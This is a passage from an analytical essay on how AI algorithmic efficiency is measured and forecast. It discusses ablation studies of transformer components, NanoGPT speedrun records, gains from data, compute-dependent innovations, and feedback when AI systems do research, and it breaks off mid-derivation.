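Defenders of the model can accept this uncertainty and still use $r$ to constrain a forecast. Suppose the growth of research effort falls permanently from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year. Once efficiency settles into steady growth again, its logarithmic growth rate is 44 per cent of the old one, whatever $r$ is. Efficiency that had been tripling each year would grow 1.6-fold a year instead, and efficiency that had been growing tenfold would grow 2.8-fold. An error in measuring past progress changes $r$ by the same proportion, so it doesn't alter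 the predicted proportional slowdown.

This is a good reply to the objection that an uncertain $r$ makes the model useless, though it assumes that $r$ stays constant and that effort drives progress. It also doesn't settle the timing, because the speed of adjustment depends on $\lambda$. In this example, the growth rate completes half of its fall in about 11 months if $\lambda$ is 1 and 22 months if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

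The range of estimates is much less useful for deciding whether $r$ exceeds one. Chan and colleagues judge that diminishing returns would not prevent an AI-driven acceleration, though they acknowledge that the data are limited and the modelling assumptions simplified. The estimates support the weaker conclusion that diminishing returns alone don't rule out such an acceleration.

### Data that would narrow the range

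Published estimates differ most for $g_A$, and data on the training compute of models released since 2024 would help most in estimating it. For $g_R$, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to count researchers separately from engineers and other staff, and to report spending on experiments and on AI inference over time. Total research spending would also be enough if companies published a price index to adjust it. No existing index suits AI research, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour.

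Learning how well labour replaces compute requires different evidence. Companies could randomly assign different amounts of staff and experimental compute to research teams. This would show the effect of each directly, but it would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

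Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change for managers to give informative answers. With equal weights and progress proportional to research effort, doubling would increase progress by 33 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.5, 41 per cent if it is 1 and 46 per cent if it is 2, and few managers could judge progress that precisely. Asking about a tenfold increase would distinguish the cases better, because it would multiply progress by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3, but managers would have less experience to base their answers on.

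## How the gains from separate components add up

If one method doubles the efficiency of training and another triples it, a model that uses both should need a sixth of the original compute. This holds only if each gain stays the same whatever else is in the system. For methods with constant compute-equivalent gains $m_1, \dots, m_n$,

$$\ln A = \ln A_0 + \sum_i \ln m_i$$

where $A_0$ is the efficiency of the starting design. A forecaster can then treat each discovery as a fixed addition to the logarithm of a single stock. On the recombination view, a method's gain depends on the components it joins, so the equation needs extra terms for pairs and larger groups. Statisticians call these terms interactions.

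The idea production function could still work if gains didn't multiply, as long as interactions between components were small or averaged out the same way every year. Large, irregular interactions would make its forecasts unreliable.

### Taking a small transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gains from components both separately and together. They ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and recording how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The target loss was 5.3, the lowest that every altered model could reach. A transformer needs about $10^{15}$ FLOP to reach it.

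| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalisation before each sub-layer | Normalisation after each sub-layer | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older optimiser | 1.67x |
| Rotary position codes | The wave-like codes of the 2017 transformer | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function in the feed-forward layers | GeLU activation function | 1.17x |
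| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09x |
| Newer schedules for the size of training updates | The 2017 schedule | under 1.05x |

Even these single gains aren't fixed numbers. For rotary codes, Gundlach and colleagues cite other estimates that range from 10 to 70 per cent.

They then reverted the activation function, normalisation, position codes and schedule together, and called the result a Retro Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but they measured 1.33 times. They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading recurrent design before 2017. Multiplication predicted a gain of 21.7 times and they measured 7.9 times, which is about two-thirds of the prediction on a logarithmic scale.

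The two-thirds figure understates the mismatch. The prediction and the measurement both include the same gain of about 6x from moving from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, so the entire shortfall comes from the later changes. On a logarithmic scale, the measured gain from those later changes is less than a quarter of the predicted gain.

But the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the method. The combined figures come from lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to results from models of many sizes. With individual training curves instead, the later changes together give a gain of 2.7x, or 78 per cent of the predicted gain in logarithms. This is arguably the fairer comparison, since the single-component gains appear to come from individual curves too. The fitted lines also use only data from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards, so using them at a loss of 5.3 means extrapolating below that range.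 Multiplying the single-component gains overstates the total under either method, but possibly by only about 30 per cent.

### Components that work better together

Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a complete design instead of adding them to an old one. Their results therefore suggest that the components reinforce each other, although the term they use for the gains, "sub-multiplicative", might suggest that the components do overlapping work.

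Suppose there are two components. Let $G_a$ and $G_b$ be the gains from adding each alone to the old design, and $G_{ab}$ the gain from adding both. Removing $b$ from the complete design costs a factor of $G_{ab}/G_a$, and removing $a$ costs $G_{ab}/G_b$. The product of these two costs is

$$\frac{G_{ab}^2}{G_a G_b}$$

which is larger than $G_{ab}$ exactly when $G_{ab} > G_a G_b$. Removal costs therefore overstate the total when components are worth more together than apart. If two components did the same job, removing one would cost little, because the other would take over, and the product would be too small.

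Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits this reading. They compare the experiment to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T. For example, in their results, moving the normalisation back to its old position reduces efficiency by a factor of 1.87, while reverting everything reduces it by only 1.33. A transformer with the old position and otherwise modern parts would therefore be about 30 per cent less efficient than one with all the old parts. Based on the individual training curves, however, this mixed design would still be about 1.4 times as efficient as the old one, so the incompatibility may be much weaker than the analogy implies.

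Imperfect tuning could also contribute. Gundlach and colleagues initially tried three sizes of training update for each altered model and kept most other settings at values that suit the modern design, so older components may look worse than they would with settings chosen for them.

The optimiser is a good example of this dependence. Adam makes transformers more efficient, yet most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or a related method. Adam's advantage also depends on the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update. The 1.67x gain in the table is for batches of 64. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD when batches were larger than 128. But they cite a 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues that found only a very small gap between the optimisers under the right settings. A single multiplier for AdamW would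 leave out these effects of architecture, batch size and other settings.

These results support the recombination view's premise that a component's value depends on which others it is combined with. A forecaster could still use a single stock, with a simple correction, if the discount were stable. For example, if combined methods always produced two-thirds of the predicted logarithmic gain, ten separate gains of 1.2x would yield 3.4x together instead of 6.2x. One experiment can't establish that the discount is stable, particularly when two ways of analysing that experiment give such different values for it.

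### Two years of speedrun records

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest founded by Keller Jordan, many people add components to the same system. Contestants compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset in the least time. They all use eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, as the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

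The gains in this log multiply to 31 by construction, because contestants measure each record against the one before it. The log therefore can't show whether separately measured gains would multiply, but it does show how much each change helped when it was added. METR also classified the ideas by origin. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x and new inventions 1.6x. On a logarithmic scale, imports and adaptations account for about 86 per cent of the improvement.

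This is some of the most direct evidence for recombination in AI, but the classification has the same weakness as patent codes. A METR researcher assigned the categories with help from an AI system, and dividing the components differently would change the shares. One of the "inventions", Bigram Hash Embedding, combines a 2017 technique with ideas from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so it could equally count as a recombination.

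Invention became more common over time, the reverse of the trend Teng found in drugs. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention (Muon, an optimiser since used in much larger models such as Kimi K2), compared with a third of the later ones. METR's explanation is that the contest began behind the research frontier, so early contestants could catch up by importing published methods, but had to find their own once they had used the obvious ones. In METR's follow-up study of the costs, *Expenditure horizon* (2026), an original change takes roughly eight times as much labour per percentage point as an imported one. That comparison excludes the labour of developing the imported methods.

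Some speedrun gains also came from removing components. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 and credits removing one feed-forward layer with saving about 1.5 seconds. Other gains came from fixing unnoticed conflicts between components. An AI system called Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the model's settings, a problem human contestants had missed for months. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran its own agents on the speedrun and found that they were very good at combining known methods but depended on human records for new ideas.

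### Separating algorithms from hardware and engineering

Training time can fall without any reduction in computation if engineers make better use of the chips, for example by fetching data while the chips are busy with something else. The speedrun holds the hardware fixed, so its gains come from either fewer operations or faster execution of the same operations.

Estimates of how much engineering and FLOP reductions each contributed seem to conflict. Engineering accounted for 9 of the roughly 28 seconds saved by the 16 changes from 2025. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by a member of the team behind the ablation study, finds that savings other than FLOP reductions amount to only 1.1x over the whole contest. A single upgrade of PyTorch, the software library in which contestants write their code, saved about 9 per cent of the time in 2024, so the 1.1x must be a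 net figure. Some changes to the model may have cut its operations by more than they cut its running time, with engineering making up the difference. The essay's FLOP counts are also only estimates, made by AI systems from the contest records.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that engineering of this kind can't sustain exponential growth. No chip can run at more than 100 per cent of its peak speed, and no number can take up less than one bit. Much of the work also only offsets new problems. If a developer buys more chips, communication between them might lower utilisation from 60 to 40 per cent, and better programming might then restore it. Counting both the recovery as a 1.5x algorithmic gain and all the new chips as extra compute counts the same improvement twice. In support of this point, a commenter on the essay collected utilisation figures from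 published training runs, which range from 30 to 55 per cent between 2019 and 2025, with little trend after 2022.

Byrnes applies these distinctions to nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model as capable as the largest GPT-2 for about \$73. Training the original cost OpenAI about \$43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. The last column of the table gives each factor's share of the logarithm of the total reduction.

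| Source of the saving | Byrnes's estimate | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 25% |
| Engineering for particular hardware | 2.5x | 14% |
| Better data | 8x | 33% |

These factors are only a plausibility check, since Byrnes chose them to be consistent with the total. Byrnes also stresses his own lack of expertise in training language models. The engineering factor has some independent support. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with Karpathy's earlier replication from 2024 and attributes about 2.25x to engineering, though by its own account some inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent, which isn't quite true, since new chips often need new software before anyone can use their features.

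The growth rate of $A$ depends on which components are counted. Over seven years, gains from learning algorithms alone average 1.26x a year. Adding data raises this to 1.7x, and adding engineering raises it to 1.9x. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 2.5x a year for matching GPT-2 seems to include engineering as well. METR describes what looks like the same estimate, a 700-fold gain calculated by Parker Whitfill, as a gain in speed on fixed hardware. It puts the reduction in operations at only 1.6x to 1.7x a year, which compounds to a 27- to 41-fold saving in training compute over seven years.

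### How large the improvements are

Most improvements are small. The first 19 speedrun records made training about 14 times as fast, an average gain of 16 per cent per record. The next 63 made it a further 2.3 times as fast by April 2026, an average gain of about 1.3 per cent, and METR reports that none contributed more than 8 per cent.

Larger improvements are rare. Gundlach and colleagues found a few gains near 2x, but most of the components they tested gave less than 1.5x. Byrnes quotes a 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a similar pattern inside AI companies, with frequent gains of about 1.2x, occasional gains of 2x and very rare ones of 10x. In the ablation study, the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer accounts for 86 per cent of the total gain, measured in logarithms, or 44 per cent on the individual training curves. The argument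 that many small discoveries average out to a smooth trend therefore fits the later years of the speedrun much better than the longer history.

The sizes of the gains also help to distinguish Kortum's account, in which equal percentage gains arrive at a steady rate, from Jones's, in which gains arrive more and more often but shrink. Speedrun records came at about 2.5 a month until January 2025 and four a month over the next 14 months, while the average gain per record fell sharply, which favours Jones. However, METR has found no trend in the percentage gains since record 19, which favours Kortum.

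The later period is too short to show whether each record added the same absolute amount of speed. If each had, the average percentage gain would have fallen only from about 2 per cent to 0.9 per cent, which is hard to detect when individual gains vary so much. Contestants also decide when to submit and may bundle several changes into one record, so the number of records isn't a reliable count of ideas.

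METR estimates that each 1 per cent improvement since record 19 has taken about 16 hours of human labour, with no clear increase while speed doubled. This is also a puzzle for the knowledge-stock model, because in Jones's 1995 function it implies a $\beta$ close to zero, meaning that ideas did not get harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the evidence is thin. It comes from interviews with two contestants and from an AI system's guesses, whose total was 37 per cent below the contestants' own figures. The contestants also said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. The log omits those ideas, so it can't be used to calculate the success rate that a recombination model requires.

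### Data as a component

The ablations and the speedrun both hold the dataset fixed, so neither can measure the gains from better data, which may be the largest source of progress. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) illustrates this with two language models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's developers added vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Any better benchmark scores for Qwen3 might therefore owe little to its design.

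Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim by training models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model, and the datasets from OpenWebText to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss isn't comparable across datasets. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0x gain and better recipes a 3.7x gain.

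Patel and Han conclude that gains from better recipes and better data are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But their measurement of the combined gain fits poorly with independence. Measured separately, recipes improved by 1.24x a year and data by 1.51x, so independent gains would multiply to 1.87x a year, or 44-fold over six years. The measured joint improvement was 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is roughly 70 per cent of the predicted gain on a log scale. Both results can hold, because an additive model can explain most of the variation even if it substantially overpredicts the score of the newest recipe combined with the newest dataset. The shortfall could mean that the gains from recipes and data overlap or that they depend on each other. It is unclear which without knowing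 the dataset used to compare recipes and the recipe used to compare datasets.

The measured gain from better data also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code and patents, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly test general English prose. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain from data quality alone at 2x to 4x, excluding the inefficiency caused by GPT-2's developers repeating their data many times.

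Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which can learn from messier text. They add that many recipe changes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, a benefit that a small-scale comparison can't measure. Their result is good evidence that data mattered more than design for small models on these benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about the largest models.

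If data is a major source of gains, neither model of progress fits it well. A data filter is a component that researchers can combine with new designs. Text that a company buys from human experts is closer to an input, like chips. The datasets that Patel and Han tested are mostly selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection can improve them only up to a limit. An idea production function fitted to years when filters were improving would not account for that limit.

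### What small ablations leave out

Reverting four components in every possible combination would require 16 versions of the model. One-at-a-time ablations, together with the complete and fully reverted versions, cover only six. Training the other ten would show which components depend on one another and would take little compute, at about $10^{15}$ FLOP each.

More runs of the same kind would cover only a small part of the field. Gundlach and colleagues tested no methods from after 2023, and they didn't test data selection, tokenisers (which split text into units) or mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The commenter who collected the utilisation figures listed more than a dozen later methods from DeepSeek and Kimi models that the study leaves out. A co-author replied that these were outside the period they had set out to explain.

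Experiments on small models also can't measure the full value of components that prevent failures in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and the newer schedules save little compute but make training more reliable. If a large run would collapse without such a component, no finite compute-equivalent gain describes its value at that scale. A leading model in 2023 used about ten billion times as much compute as these ablations, and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale.

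## Whether gains depend on the amount of compute

A scale-dependent innovation is a method whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. If the gain rises with compute, measured efficiency can keep growing for years after the method is discovered, because developers use it to train larger and larger models. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of its own ablation study, suggests that much of the apparent algorithmic progress came about this way.

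If gains depend on the amount of compute, an unchanged method can become more valuable when it is used with more compute. Neither model allows for this in its simple form. In the knowledge-stock model, $A$ grows only when research adds to it. In Jones's and Kortum's search models, a recipe keeps the quality it had when researchers first tested it.

### LSTMs and transformers at different sizes

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same collection of web pages and compared how fast the loss fell as compute grew. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design and gave the LSTM a single layer because two layers did worse at every scale. The final runs took three days on eight V100 chips.

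They then took the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute $C$, from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards, and fitted

$$L - 1.9 = k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of scale removes.

| Design | $k$ | $\alpha$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Ten times more compute cuts the removable part of the loss by 14 per cent for an LSTM and by 19 per cent for a modern transformer, so the transformer's advantage widens with scale. The two transformers have nearly the same scaling exponent, and replacing AdamW with SGD hardly changed the exponent either. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the optimiser and the other later components as scale-invariant. If the 0.004 difference between the two transformers' exponents is real, the modern one's gain would still rise from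 1.2x at $10^{17}$ FLOP to about 2x at $10^{22}$, but a difference that small is sensitive to rounding.

### Extending the lines to 2023 budgets

To turn the fits into a compute-equivalent gain, take a transformer's budget, find its loss, and ask how much compute an LSTM would need for the same loss. With $10^{17}$ FLOP, a modern transformer's removable loss is

$$86.2 \times (10^{17})^{-0.093} \approx 2.262$$

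and an LSTM reaches that with

$$C = \left(\frac{39.7}{2.262}\right)^{1/0.067} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{18}$$

The gain is the LSTM's budget divided by the transformer's, about 37x. Gundlach and colleagues put the typical budget of a notable model in 2023 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. For a transformer with that budget, the same steps give a removable loss of 0.7567, an LSTM budget of $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and a gain of about 3,600x. The gain grows as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the transformer's budget and $0.39 = 0.093/0.067 - 1$, so every tenfold increase in $C$ multiplies the gain by 2.4.

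The larger number is uncertain. An LSTM exponent that rounds to 0.067 could be anywhere from 0.0665, which gives a gain of 5,600x, to 0.0675, which gives 2,300x. The calculation also extrapolates the LSTM trend more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The result also depends on which model has the compute budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$. If the LSTM has it and the transformer has to match its performance, the gain is only about 365x. If the gain were constant, the two calculations would agree.

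### Balancing model size against data

The second scale-dependent innovation is a rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow in about equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Later studies traced the 2020 result to the use of small models, an incomplete count of parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

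Gundlach and colleagues assume the 2022 scaling law is correct and calculate how much compute the 2020 rule wastes. With $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their formulas for the 2020 rule give a model with 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens (units of text). The 2022 rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, which lowers the removable loss from 0.53 to 0.43. A developer following the 2022 rule could reach 0.53 with $3.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, so the gain is 3.7x.

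The formulas give a gain of 1.5x at $10^{17}$ FLOP, almost none at $10^{19}$, where the two rules nearly agree, and about 18x at $10^{24}$, so this gain does not follow a power law. These figures are for a hypothetical developer. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which rule, if either, the developers of many models followed.

### How much of the record this explains

Stacking the pieces, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 352x to replacing LSTMs with transformers that follow the 2020 rule, 3.7x to the rebalancing, and 2.6x to everything else they include. That last group contains mixture-of-experts designs, for which they took a gain of 2x from the literature. The total is about 3,360x since 2012, and the first two items make up 88 per cent of it in logarithms. (The 3,600x above is a different quantity, because it compares an LSTM directly with a modern transformer that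 has no mixture of experts.)

Ho and colleagues' trend implies 22,000x over the same period, which leaves a gap of 6.5x. Better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents might explain the gap. The first version of the study, from November 2025, estimated a total of 6,930x, and revising the experiments halved that figure.

The estimated total gain depends heavily on the gap between the transformer and LSTM scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed this gap by 25 per cent. When they held the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they held the coefficient $k$ fixed instead, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The narrower range is fairer, since changing the exponents with $k$ fixed contradicts the losses they measured. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the total in every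 case, so their large share of the gains is better supported than any particular estimate of the total.

The same reconstruction implies much slower progress for small models. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20x, less than the 32x expected from Moore's law over ten years.

### The same models, two growth rates

Gundlach and colleagues calculate how efficiency would change across a sequence of mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical except that each uses more training compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute budgets grow. Their efficiency relative to a dense transformer, one without the mixture of experts, stays at 2x.

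With a single stock $A$, the choice of reference method would not affect the measured growth rate, because the reference would have a fixed efficiency and dividing by a constant leaves a growth rate unchanged. The choice matters here because the LSTM's relative efficiency depends on the compute budget. A forecaster could therefore measure rapid growth against an old baseline, project it forward correctly, and still learn nothing about how much better next year's methods will be than today's.

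A function of compute can replace the single number. Let $A(C, t)$ be the efficiency of the best methods available at date $t$, relative to a fixed reference method, for a model with training budget $C$. As budgets grow at rate $g_C$, measured efficiency grows at

$$\frac{d \ln A}{dt} = \frac{\partial \ln A}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial \ln A}{\partial \ln C}\, g_C$$

The first term is the contribution of new methods at a fixed budget, and the second is what existing methods gain from larger budgets. For the transformer relative to the LSTM, the fitted value of $\partial \ln A/\partial \ln C$ is 0.39. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the second term alone gives annual growth by a factor of $4.1^{0.39} \approx 1.73$, or 73 per cent. This is somewhat higher than the published 63 per cent, which the rounded exponents do not reproduce.

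An idea production function can describe only the first term, but the data used to estimate it contain both. Chan and colleagues warn that this confounding biases estimates of the returns to research upward. In the earlier example, efficiency triples each year, research effort grows 2.5-fold and $r$ is about 1.2. If larger budgets account for a factor of 1.63, new methods contribute only a factor of 1.84 and $r$ falls to about 0.67. This assumes that the historical trend contains the whole LSTM effect, which nobody has shown, but it illustrates how the correction could move $r$ from above one to below one.

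J. Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, August 2026) compares the two cases using the first version's numbers. With the compute growth that actually occurred, efficiency rose 21,400x between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP, it would have risen 155x, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain would still have come from the transformer. A forecaster who expects no other advance as large as the transformer would have to assume a much longer doubling time at that budget.

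Gains that grow with compute still depend on research. In the worked example, the transformer was worth 37x at the small budget and 3,600x at the large one. The additional factor of 97 required both the invention and the larger budget, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit between them. More compute without the transformer would have left developers on the LSTM line. Forecasts need an explicit term for this interaction. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* by letting compute investment drive algorithmic progress.

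### Recipes whose ranking changes

The recombination view needs a similar change. A combination that loses to the best known method at $10^{17}$ FLOP may beat it at $10^{22}$, so "the best recipe so far" is defined only for a given compute budget. Forethought describes pools of possibilities that become available as compute grows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that rewards answers people prefer, is a plausible example. Epoch AI thinks it would have been of little use for a model as small as GPT-2, although it became important for GPT-4.

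On this view, larger budgets also make good recipes easier to recognise. At a budget where a well-built transformer is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, a badly built one might still be 100 times as efficient, and researchers would notice either advantage. Delays in finding a method also matter less, because a method found later starts with a larger gain. Forethought concludes that if developers keep scaling up compute, attempts to hold back algorithmic progress will be less effective than people expect, but a cap on training runs will be more effective than they expect.

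It is less clear how fast algorithms would improve if compute stayed constant, and Forethought leaves the question open. Past progress at a fixed budget was slower than the headline trend, which is a reason to forecast slower progress. But if each scale has its own pool of methods, the record at small budgets is a poor guide to what researchers would find at much larger ones, and progress could be faster.

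### Gains that shrink with scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already sorted innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They estimated the transformer's gain at 20x to 50x, using the translation results in its original paper. For example, the best earlier English-to-French system took $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train, and the smaller transformer took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$. Gundlach and colleagues' lines give about 77x at 2017 compute budgets, which is reasonably close for such different methods.

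Sanderson and colleagues then tested several components on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They expected the gains from multi-query attention and sparse attention, which use fewer computing resources than standard attention, to grow with scale. They expected layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings to help equally at both sizes.

| Component | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
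| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position codes | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation, rotary codes and FlashAttention together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

FlashAttention is a faster way of running the attention calculation on a chip. Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their classification, but the support is weak. The methods classed as compute-dependent never beat the baseline, and the combined gain from those classed as compute-independent fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, the compute-independent methods would add little in a large model.

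However, two sizes can't establish a trend, and every run stopped after 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000. The entry for sparse attention also looks wrong, because sparse attention finished the larger run with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should mean a gain of at least 1 under the study's own definition. The safest reading is that a component's gain can rise or fall with scale, and that a label such as "compute-independent" needs a test over a wide range of compute budgets.

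### The compute needed to find an innovation

A method that helps only at large scale could still take little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and added up the compute used in each original paper's experiments. The transformer experiments took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and needed no full training run to check.

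Among the remaining published innovations, development compute grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), more slowly than the 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. This suggests that useful experiments do not have to grow in proportion to the largest models, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle. But Barnett did not count failed experiments or later work that checked whether an innovation still held at scale, and the compute for those checks is the most likely to grow with the largest models.

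Barnett also estimates that about half of the innovations could have been developed under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute might slow it substantially.

The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because Barnett counts every innovation equally and considers only its discovery. The transformer's experiments would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap, and its advantage over the LSTM was already about 29x in Gundlach and colleagues' small runs. Researchers could therefore have found the transformer under the cap without being able to gain most of its benefit. Other methods might be harder to find, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of an algorithm that researchers would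 discard because it hurts performance in small experiments, even though it helps at large scales. Researchers cannot tell how many such algorithms exist from a catalogue of adopted methods.

### Small experiments, older methods and missing data

Epoch AI accepts that scale dependence probably explains part of the measured progress but objects to the "heroically" long extrapolation, which extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The slope might change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' transformer exponent agrees with a 2024 replication that found 0.092 to 0.106, though Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with different data and a different tokeniser. There is much less evidence for the LSTM exponent. Few people have studied how LSTMs scale, whereas the field spent years learning to tune transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. In earlier research,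 a 2021 study of speech models found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, while several other studies found that the design made little difference to the exponent.

The study may also understate scale dependence because of its 2023 cut-off. It assigns mixture-of-experts designs a constant 2x gain, whereas Forethought cites two later scaling studies that found gains of 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20x at $10^{20}$ FLOP, both rising with compute. These estimates differ widely, but if either study is right that gains rise with compute, the sequence of models that showed no growth in gains against a dense transformer would show some.

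Data is a larger omission, because Beren and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* both credit it with most of the recent progress. But the oldest design in that paper's comparison, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the modest gain from better recipes is compatible with a very large gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved during the year before its 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence. The two explanations can also overlap, because data might change how quickly performance improves with compute. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all.

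Reinforcement learning is the hardest case to assess. Reasoning models improve by attempting problems and receiving a reward for correct answers, so a model has to succeed some of the time before it can learn. Forethought takes this requirement and reports that small models plateau early as signs that the method depends on scale, but calls the matter deeply uncertain. Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning varies with compute. Measuring this would require an agreed test of whether the training carries over to unfamiliar tasks, and controls for the earlier stages of training that affect the result.

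## What happens when AI does the research

Until recently, research effort came from outside the models. Companies hired people and bought chips, and algorithmic efficiency rose in response. When AI systems do part of the research, better algorithms also produce better researchers. This has begun at Anthropic, which reported, according to Chan and colleagues, that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

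The knowledge-stock model treats research done by AI as additional research effort. Researchers using a recombination model have to specify how AI helps, because AI systems could test more combinations, predict which are worth testing, or join ideas too far apart for one person to know both.

### A loop through capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues add AI capabilities, $C$, to the idea production function. Capabilities depend on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and they contribute to research effort. With training compute and all other outside inputs fixed, a rise in $A$ affects the flow $\dot{A}$ in two ways. First, existing knowledge affects research with elasticity $1-\beta$, as before. Second, greater efficiency raises capabilities, which add to research effort and so lead to new improvements.

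Elasticities multiply along a route and add across routes, so the total elasticity of $\dot{A}$ with respect to $A$ is

$$(1-\beta) + \lambda\,\varepsilon_{RC}\,\varepsilon_{CA}$$

where $\varepsilon_{RC}$ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capabilities and $\varepsilon_{CA}$ is the elasticity of capabilities with respect to efficiency. Growth accelerates by itself if the total exceeds one. Subtracting $1-\beta$ from both sides and dividing by $\beta$ gives

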